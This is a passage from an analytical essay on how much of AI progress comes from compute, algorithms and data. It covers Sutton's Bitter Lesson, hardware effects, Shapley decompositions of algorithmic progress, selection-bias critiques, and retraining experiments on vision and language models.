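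BP could judge its geological models by whether its wells struck oil, so it did not need a public leaderboard. That suggests private measurement can be enough to turn computing power into progress, but the estimate for BP is fragile. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or unreliable. They also had to correct for oil becoming harder to find as companies use up the easy locations.

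### Early experiments with larger datasets

Sutton mentions huge training sets only in passing, but researchers had made a separate case for data long before his essay. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied programs that choose between words people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Training examples for this task cost nothing, because published text nearly always contains the right word. At the time, language researchers usually compared methods after training them on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news articles, scientific abstracts and other sources, and trained four simple learning methods on larger and larger portions of this text.

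Accuracy kept rising as the training text grew well beyond a million words, so researchers could make progress on this task by collecting more text, without inventing a better algorithm. The result also exposes a problem with small, fixed training sets in benchmarks, which cannot show which method would do best with a thousand times more data. But few tasks in 2001 came with free labels, so most researchers could not have made progress this way.

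Computer vision researchers had gained more powerful processors and larger networks over the years, but in 2017 they were still pre-training on the same standard set of about a million ImageNet photographs. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tried 300 million images from an internal Google collection. An algorithm had labelled these images, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The researchers pre-trained the same 101-layer network on either ImageNet or the larger collection, then adapted it to several benchmarks.

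The larger collection helped on every task. On COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures, the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100, and to 37.4 when the network trained on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. Sun and colleagues also tried subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and found that performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Larger networks benefited more. On COCO, the gain was 1.87 points for a network with 50 layers and about 3 points for one with 152.

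These comparisons did not hold compute fixed. The network trained on 300 million images took 36 million training steps, compared with 5 million for the ImageNet network. Its lead on a COCO validation set was only half a point after 12 million steps and 2.3 points after 36 million. The ImageNet network had already seen each photograph about 150 times, so more steps might not have helped it much. The new images seem to have been valuable partly because they let the network keep learning from extra compute. The logarithmic curve has the same limitation, since training made four passes over each subset and ten times as many images therefore meant ten times as much compute.

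Sun and colleagues complain that researchers put enormous effort into engineering and tuning but almost none into collecting data. If so, ImageNet may have both helped computer vision and held it back after 2012, because its fixed size became the default for five years. Google built its much larger collection from the data behind its image search, and no contest prompted it to do so.

### The human design that remains

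The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that scaled-up systems need as much human ingenuity as before, but in different places. The networks that succeeded in computer vision have a convolutional design, which people built to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks estimates that learning this ability from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose a network design and training procedure for each problem and put knowledge into the labels, and Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore all this work.

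Sutton concedes part of this in his essay, where he lists convolution among the few things that modern vision networks build in. The disagreement is about how much to build in, and the evidence so far favours Sutton. As one reader of Brooks's post points out, image filters learned by networks replaced the features that experts had designed by hand. The same reader expects the best systems always to combine some built-in knowledge with brute force. That seems sensible, and it leaves researchers with many designs to compare, which benchmarks help them do.

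Brooks also objected that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was slowing, and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. He was right about who could pay, but training compute kept growing, mostly because companies spent more. Thompson and colleagues likewise found that people's computing power grew faster than hardware improved because they spent more on it.

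Whether computing power grows through cheaper chips or higher spending matters for Sutton's premise. Cheaper chips become available whatever AI researchers do, so they could drive progress without benchmarks, whereas higher spending may depend partly on benchmark scores.

### Hardware and diminishing returns

Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, questions whether the methods that win are the best ones. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had worked out the main components of neural networks by 1989, but the networks lost this lottery at first because ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplications that large networks require. They won it later with graphics processors, which were developed for video games and could do many of these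 operations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

Hooker's history supports the view that hardware determines when progress happens, but it weakens Sutton's inference that a kind of method is best because it won. Her more recent example is capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for standard neural networks. If such a design does badly on a leaderboard, the idea may be weak, or researchers may have been unable to train it at a useful scale.

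A defender of Sutton could answer that making good use of real machines is part of what makes a method good, and that chipmakers will adapt to a promising idea. The second claim is doubtful because, by Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so companies design for methods that already have customers. She acknowledges that it is hard to know how a rejected idea would have done on different hardware, so nobody knows how often a worse method has won because it suited the available machines.

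Her other objection is that returns to scale are diminishing. Between two versions of Google's Inception network, the parameter count rose from 21.8 million to 41.1 million, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Like Donoho's complaint about brutal scaling, this pattern concerns the resources needed for future progress more than the causes of past progress.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) revisits whether bigger is always better. Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing, since small new models now routinely beat much larger old ones. Some of the evidence comes from two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for language models, as Dubach explains in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Parameter count is an imperfect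 guide to compute, because a small model may have trained on far more text, but the trend is consistent with the general fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

Scaling laws do not settle the matter, because they mostly predict loss, and a lower loss does not translate smoothly into better performance on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Performance may well have improved in many of the other cases, but not predictably.

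### Whether language models fit the lesson

Many people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton himself is unsure whether these models are an example of it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they exploit massive computation. But they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to eventually overtake language models, which he says would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

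Patel suggested using a language model as the starting point for learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training with reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of its steps without learning about the physical world. He added that researchers could always have started from human knowledge in this way, but that doing so had always turned out badly in practice because they became attached to that approach.

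Sutton's doubts make the lesson harder to use as evidence. Language models are the lesson's greatest success if they count as a general method, but a large exception, at least for now, if they count as a way of building in human knowledge. Sutton was relaxed about this, and called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

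His preferred alternative, a program that learns from experience, also needs a goal so that it can tell which of its actions worked, and computing power does not provide one. In chess and Go, the rules define the goal, so a program can play millions of games against itself and score every result. For most other tasks, people first have to decide what counts as success and how to measure it, which is much the same work as designing a benchmark.

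## Statistical decompositions of published results

In regressions on computing power alone, like those for chess and weather forecasts, the estimated effect of computing power includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same years. Several later studies try to correct this by adding a term for better methods. Most claims about how much of the progress in AI came from compute and how much from algorithms, such as half from each, come from these studies.

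### Using dates to measure methods

Researchers collect published AI models and record each one's date, training compute, dataset size and benchmark score. They then fit a scaling law whose terms improve with time. If a network from 2016 scores higher than one from 2012 that used the same compute and data, scale cannot explain the difference. The coefficient on the date captures it instead, and the researchers use that coefficient to measure algorithmic progress.

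These decompositions do not record which methods each network used, so the date stands in for everything that improved from year to year, including network designs, training procedures, data quality and the skill of the people who tuned the settings.

A simpler approach is to pick a score and track the least compute anyone needed to reach it, but the result depends heavily on the score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. Early networks could hardly have reached 88% however much compute they used, so almost any later success looks like an enormous reduction in compute.

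The simple approach also relies on very few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives an example of the absurd estimates this can produce. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Fitting one curve to all the models avoids this problem, but researchers then have to assume the curve's shape.

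### Erdil and Besiroglu's equation

Erdil and Besiroglu started from a dataset of 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet. Most papers did not report training compute, so they estimated it from each network's design and the length of its training. Their equation is

$$\sigma^{-1}(P) = \sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(C)\,\sigma(D)\big) + \varepsilon$$

with

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

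$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln(\text{data})$$

$P$ is the share of test photographs that a network labels correctly with a single guess. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is its inverse. $C$ is effective compute and $D$ is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012, which was $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The random term $\varepsilon$ covers variation that the other terms don't explain.

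The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ set the starting point. The coefficients $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ and $\beta_{\text{data}}$ measure how much it helps to add compute or images. The two coefficients on year measure how much better researchers became at using a given amount of each.

Because $\sigma(C)$ and $\sigma(D)$ are multiplied, a network needs both compute and data. With the fitted values $\alpha_1 = 0.889$ and $\beta_1 = 1.783$, AlexNet's predicted accuracy is $0.709 \times 0.856$, or about 61%, compared with an actual accuracy of about 63%. Unlimited compute would raise the first factor to 1, so the predicted accuracy with AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012 could not exceed 86%.

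The estimates are 0.159 for $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and 0.154 for $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$. A year of progress therefore adds about as much to $C$ as multiplying compute by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and found that, on average, methods halved the compute needed every 8.95 months, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

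The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Because the savings compound, the two ends of this interval imply very different reductions over several years. Over eight years, a halving time of nine months would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,700, compared with 14 at the slow end of the interval and over 100 million at the fast end.

The estimate of $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is only 0.019 and is not statistically different from zero. By this account, better methods mostly let researchers do more with the same compute, and there is little evidence that the methods let them do more with the same images.

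### How the Shapley value divides a joint gain

Percentages are harder to get than halving times, because compute and methods affect each other's contribution. An invented example with the fitted coefficients shows the difficulty. A network from 2016 has the methods of its time, 100 times AlexNet's compute and the same training images. The equation predicts these accuracies:

| Methods | Compute | Predicted accuracy |
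|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's | 60.7% |
| 2016 | AlexNet's | 71.1% |
| 2012 | 100 times AlexNet's | 71.2% |
| 2016 | 100 times AlexNet's | 78.1% |

The total gain is 17.4 percentage points. If the methods change first, they add 10.4 points and compute then adds 7.0, so methods account for 60% of the gain. If compute changes first, it adds 10.5 points and methods then add 6.9, so methods account for 40%. Each change adds less once the other has been made, since accuracy is closer to its ceiling.

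The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every order. Methods get the average of 10.4 and 6.9, which is 8.65 points, and compute gets the average of 10.5 and 7.0, which is 8.75. The two shares add up to the whole gain, and each is about half. For $n$ factors the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ f(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - f(S_{\pi,i}) \big]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the credit for factor $i$, $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of factors that come before $i$ in that order, and $f$ is the predicted accuracy once a given set of factors has changed. With methods, compute and data there are six orders.

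Averaging is a fair rule for sharing credit, and provably the only one with a certain set of desirable properties, but it adds no information about causes. In the example, either change adds 3.5 points less when it comes second, and the Shapley value splits that overlap evenly. The result also depends on the fitted equation being accurate for networks that nobody built, such as one with 2012 methods and 100 times the compute.

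### Shares of progress in computer vision

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this calculation to pairs of well-known networks. ResNet-50 is a version of the design that won the ImageNet challenge in 2015, and ViT-H/14 is a large image transformer introduced in 2020. ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are later variants of ResNet.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
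| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Across all the pairs tested, methods account for between 25% and 71% of the gain. This is difficult to reconcile with either the simplest version of the strong compute explanation, in which scale produces nearly all of the gain, or the view that clever methods alone transformed computer vision.

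The share for methods is highest in the early years, when the ImageNet challenge was at its height. This is partly because of the contest's rules. AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same set of images, so data could not receive any credit. Compute had also not yet grown as much as it did later. The high share therefore does not necessarily show that the contest was good at producing and selecting methods, as a defender of benchmarks might argue.

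The percentages are also less certain than their decimals suggest. The dataset was so small that several different sets of coefficients fitted it almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu guided the fit with prior assumptions about plausible values, because without them the coefficients for data were sometimes unrealistic. They also assumed that methods improved at a constant rate, because they had too few early networks to test this.

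### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the same approach on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers have used for decades. Their equation takes the scaling law for loss and lets both of its terms shrink with time:

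$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha} e^{-ut} + B\,D^{-\beta} e^{-vt}$$

As before, $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The variable $t$ is the number of years from a fixed starting date to the model's publication, and $u$ and $v$ set how fast the two terms shrink over time. The formula omits the constant $E$, the loss that remains at infinite scale, because the data were insufficient to estimate it. The ratio $u/\alpha$ is the yearly growth in what a parameter can do, and $v/\beta$ is the same for a token. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the sum of the two ratios is the growth rate of effective compute.

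Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. They tried about 90 versions of the equation. Combining the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

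This became the standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency as 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI now lists a much wider interval, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, recalculated on updated data, with the central estimate still at about threefold.

The shares of progress attributed to scale and to better methods depend on how they are calculated. Extending the trends from 2014 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute. Their Shapley analysis of predicted performance attributes a larger share to scale, from 60% to 95%. Between a simple network from 2012 and GPT-3, for example, larger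 models and more text account for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) is cautious about its own estimate of a 22,000-fold saving in compute, since nothing in its data shows a saving that large. The estimate multiplies together many years of smaller savings, assuming that old and new improvements work equally well at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes that assumption with retraining experiments, which suggest that much of the measured progress follows growth in compute more closely than it follows time.

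A deeper problem is that compute and methods improved together, as they did in weather forecasting, so many different divisions of credit fit the data about equally well. The chosen equation predicted held-out models accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.91, but an equation can predict well and still divide the credit wrongly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same concern about later work that builds on such estimates, because all the data come from a period when compute was growing quickly.

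The results show signs of this instability. In the published fit, most of the progress in methods comes from better use of data and very little from better use of parameters. According to Epoch AI's review, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this split, although the estimate of total progress stayed fairly stable.

### Newer estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues chose old benchmarks because most others do not last. Models soon score close to 100% on a new test, after which it can no longer show improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted

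$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s_b\,(c_m - d_b)\big)$$

where $c_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $d_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $s_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

The next step was to relate capability to compute:

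$$c_m = k \ln F_m + q_m$$

$F_m$ is the model's training compute, $q_m$ is the quality of its methods and data, and $k$ is the benefit of extra compute. Compute and methods grew together, so Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's LLaMA models rather than from all models at once. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe and data, so a larger model's advantage should come from compute alone.

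The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. This is a better way to separate compute from methods, but it uses only three families of four models each. The LLaMA 3.1 family alone implies a 20-fold gain a year, and the other two imply 4-fold and 5-fold gains. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Estimating $k$ from all models gives a gain of only 2.7-fold a year, probably because some of the benefit of better methods is then attributed to compute.

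Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some companies have private methods that others lack. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

$$\sigma^{-1}(y_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

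where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the advantage of the period in which the model appeared, and stands for methods that everyone shares. The term $\nu_j$ is the advantage of its developer, the "secret sauce", and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the model.

Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models, and differences between developers explain about 14%. Another 47% is specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues also used the Shapley value here, but to divide up the variation in scores between models. Many of these models were small, and none was so recent that it couldn't be compared with the rest. Their 32% is therefore not comparable with Erdil and Besiroglu's 44%, which is a share of the improvement from one network to another.

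The decomposition is very different for the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B led the first period with a score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the last with 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 on the transformed scale $\sigma^{-1}$. Compute contributed +2.9, shared methods +0.7, the developers' own methods +0.3 and the model-specific term −1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

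That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute is put at about 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. OpenAI does not publish such figures, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for large closed models. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, so is the estimated contribution of compute, and the negative model-specific term hides the error. When they repeated the analysis without these models, compute was still the largest factor.

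The choice of end point matters even more. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to the research collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With their average value of $k$, this difference is equivalent to using about 28 times as much compute. A decomposition that ended with GPT-5 would therefore attribute far more of the progress to methods.

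GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left such models out because they had no data on the compute used while answering. The whole literature has this gap, and it is serious because the leading models are now all reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that companies publish too little about the later stages of training, where models learn to reason, for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

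Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain for shared methods between the first period and the last, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Their coefficients show no gain between the second period and the last, so the yearly average may reflect a single jump rather than a steady trend.

These rates seem to agree reasonably well, with central estimates from about 2.5-fold to 6-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses different evidence, the falling cost of running models on benchmarks, and estimates about threefold a year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and, as far as possible, competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, and notes that existing sources differ by an order of magnitude.

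The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Besiroglu helped write both of the earlier studies, and several researchers worked on more than one of the later ones. More importantly, most of the studies infer the quality of methods from the same historical record, in which compute grew as methods improved, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

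*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies one way this could happen. In the equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, every laboratory has methods of the same quality in any given year. Real laboratories differ, and they choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their methods are.

Whitfill gives the example of a race between Anthropic and xAI. If Anthropic's methods let it release the better model with a modest amount of data, it has little reason to gather more, while xAI has to make up for weaker methods with scale. Anyone who compares the two companies without knowing about their methods will conclude that scale hardly helps.

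A milder case with invented numbers shows how this distorts the estimate. Suppose that ten times more compute always adds 10 points to a score. Lab A uses 1 unit of compute and Lab B uses 100, but Lab A has better methods, which add 10 points to its score. Two years later, both labs use ten times more compute, and improved methods have added another 10 points to each lab's score.

| | Compute at first | Score at first | Compute later | Score later |
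|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Lab B | 100 | 70 | 1,000 | 90 |

In both years, Lab B has 100 times more compute than Lab A but scores only 10 points higher. An analyst who assumes the labs' methods are equally good concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, half the true effect. Each lab gains 20 points over the two years. The analyst attributes 5 points to compute and 15 to methods, although each contributed 10.

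The estimate of the compute-equivalent gain is even further off. The true gain from methods equals that from using ten times as much compute. But if a tenfold increase in compute seems to add only 5 points, an apparent gain of 15 points from methods looks equivalent to three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times as much compute.

The bias can also go the other way. If Lab A had both the better methods and the larger computer, the analyst would overstate the effect of scale. If the two amounts of compute were swapped and the other numbers stayed the same, the analyst would credit methods with only 5 points and estimate the tenfold gain as 2.2-fold.

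Whitfill proves a general version for dataset size. Let $\epsilon$ be the part of a laboratory's quality that the date does not predict. Under mild conditions, the estimated rate of progress is too high when $\epsilon$ and the logarithm of dataset size are negatively correlated, and too low when they are positively correlated. Nobody knows the sign of the correlation. It could be negative, because good methods may reduce the need for data, as in the example of Anthropic and xAI, or positive, because the companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers.

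Some evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. Experiments that train models with one fixed recipe give an exponent $\beta$, which measures how much extra data helps, of about 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04 from published models. The rate of progress is $v/\beta$, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Correcting it would reduce a threefold gain each year to a gain of about 13% a year.

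Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the factor of nine should not be treated as a correction, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran a simulation with their dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (−0.5), though these numbers depend on how much laboratories differ.

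Anson Ho, a lead author of the criticised study, accepted the point in Epoch AI's review and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The newer studies only partly address it. Comparing LLaMA models within a family removes differences between laboratories from the estimate of $k$. The developer terms used by Mertens and colleagues remove lasting differences between companies, but a single company's models also vary. After accounting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times more compute-efficient than one at the 10th. The bias remains if companies give more compute to their most promising recipes or use it to compensate for weaker ones.

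Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or using a natural experiment, such as an event that changed how much compute laboratories had without affecting their methods.

### Where benchmarks enter the equations

In all of these equations, benchmark results appear only on the left-hand side, as the performance to be explained. Any effect benchmarks had on research is already included in the quantities on the right-hand side.

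In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, ImageNet provides both the accuracy $P$ and the 1.28 million images that define one unit of data. If the ImageNet contest led researchers to adopt better designs sooner, $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is larger. If it persuaded companies to buy more processors, later networks used more compute. Suppose that methods and the logarithm of compute would both have grown half as fast between AlexNet and ResNet-50 without the contest. The contest would have caused a large part of the progress, but the published shares would still be 65% for methods and 35% for compute.

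Benchmarks can also inflate the estimated contribution of methods without improving the models much. A developer who tunes a model to a particular test gets a higher score from the same compute, and these studies attribute such gains to better methods. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, the gain from shared methods rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. That may have produced real mathematical ability, higher scores on this kind of test, or both.

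The fitted curves describe models that had already passed some selection by benchmark score, and they leave out most of the attempts that failed. Most of the scores used by Mertens and colleagues come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and their sample ends in the month the leaderboard closed. Developers could watch their rank on it while deciding what to train next. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three of the top models from each paper, and researchers rarely publish a network that scores badly.

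The same kind of regression can estimate the effect of a particular method when some models use it and others do not. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on 103 transformers and 127 models of other designs to estimate that the transformer was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They could not estimate the effect of shared benchmarks this way, because every model in their data came from a field that already used shared benchmarks.

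## Experiments that retrain models with one input changed

Published results come from laboratories that chose their own methods, data and compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of the three using regressions. Some researchers have instead trained old and new models themselves, changing one input and keeping the others as constant as they could. These experiments can show which inputs improved the models, though not how AI would have progressed without benchmarks. The latest experiments point to training data, which developers have often selected using benchmark scores.

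### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute 15 well-known image networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. To match it, a network had to include the right label among five guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes over the training set. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

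Every network was trained on the same photographs, so new data cannot explain the gain. But the size of the measured gain depends on details of training. At first, many of the newer networks reached the target on the 31st pass, when the standard schedule cut the size of each adjustment. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. AlexNet had nearly finished learning after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

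The choice of target may matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu got a halving time of 7.7 months for an easy target and three weeks for a hard one, and Epoch AI estimates that this choice can change the measured pace of progress about tenfold. But when Hernandez and Brown tried one harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, they got a halving time of 17 months, so moderate changes in the target may have little effect.

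The 44-fold figure measures progress from AlexNet onward, so it excludes whatever made AlexNet possible, even though AlexNet is the advance that people most often credit to the ImageNet contest. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a first-time achievement of this kind could represent a further 100-fold gain or more.

### Rebuilding a network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the handwritten-digit network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. The rebuilt network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

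Karpathy then kept the network small and added ideas from the following 33 years. These included a newer optimizer, slightly shifted copies of the training images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. He also tried a training set about seven times larger. The table gives the number of misread digits.

| Methods | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
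|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern | 32 | 24 |

Switching to modern methods removes 50 errors if done before adding the extra data and 30 if done after. Adding the extra data removes 28 errors if done first and 8 if done second. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, crediting methods with 40 of the 58 errors removed and data with 18.

However, compute also varied. Training with the modern methods took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989. Training with the old methods on the larger dataset took about 30 times as many steps as the original run. Karpathy also checked the test errors after each change and kept the ideas that helped. This is selection by benchmark on a very small scale, and it probably makes the modern methods look slightly better than they are.

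He soon ran out of changes that helped. Many later inventions are useful mainly in much larger networks, and a miniature transformer could not match the old design. Someone in 1989 with today's knowledge would still have needed a bigger computer to improve the results much further.

### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues investigated whether the same holds for language models. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

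| Component | Older version | Modern version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which transforms each unit's output | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
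| Schedule for the size of adjustments | Several | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reversing four of the changes at once, all except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main design for language before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

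They explain the shortfall by imagining a modern car with a Model T engine. The engine might run worse there than in the original car, because the other parts don't suit it. Anyone who judged engines this way would overestimate how much engines had improved. The same problem affects any ablation that starts from a modern model, including those that developers publish to show the value of a new component.

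At this scale, all the tested changes together gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and other changes raises the total to about 76-fold at most, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters respectively, and fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

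$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

This simplifies DeepMind's scaling law by replacing model size and data with training compute $C$ and setting the loss that remains at infinite scale to 1.9. For the transformers, $A$ was 86.2 and $\alpha$ was 0.093. For the LSTMs, $A$ was 39.7 and $\alpha$ was 0.067.

The compute each design needs for the same loss follows from setting the two curves equal:

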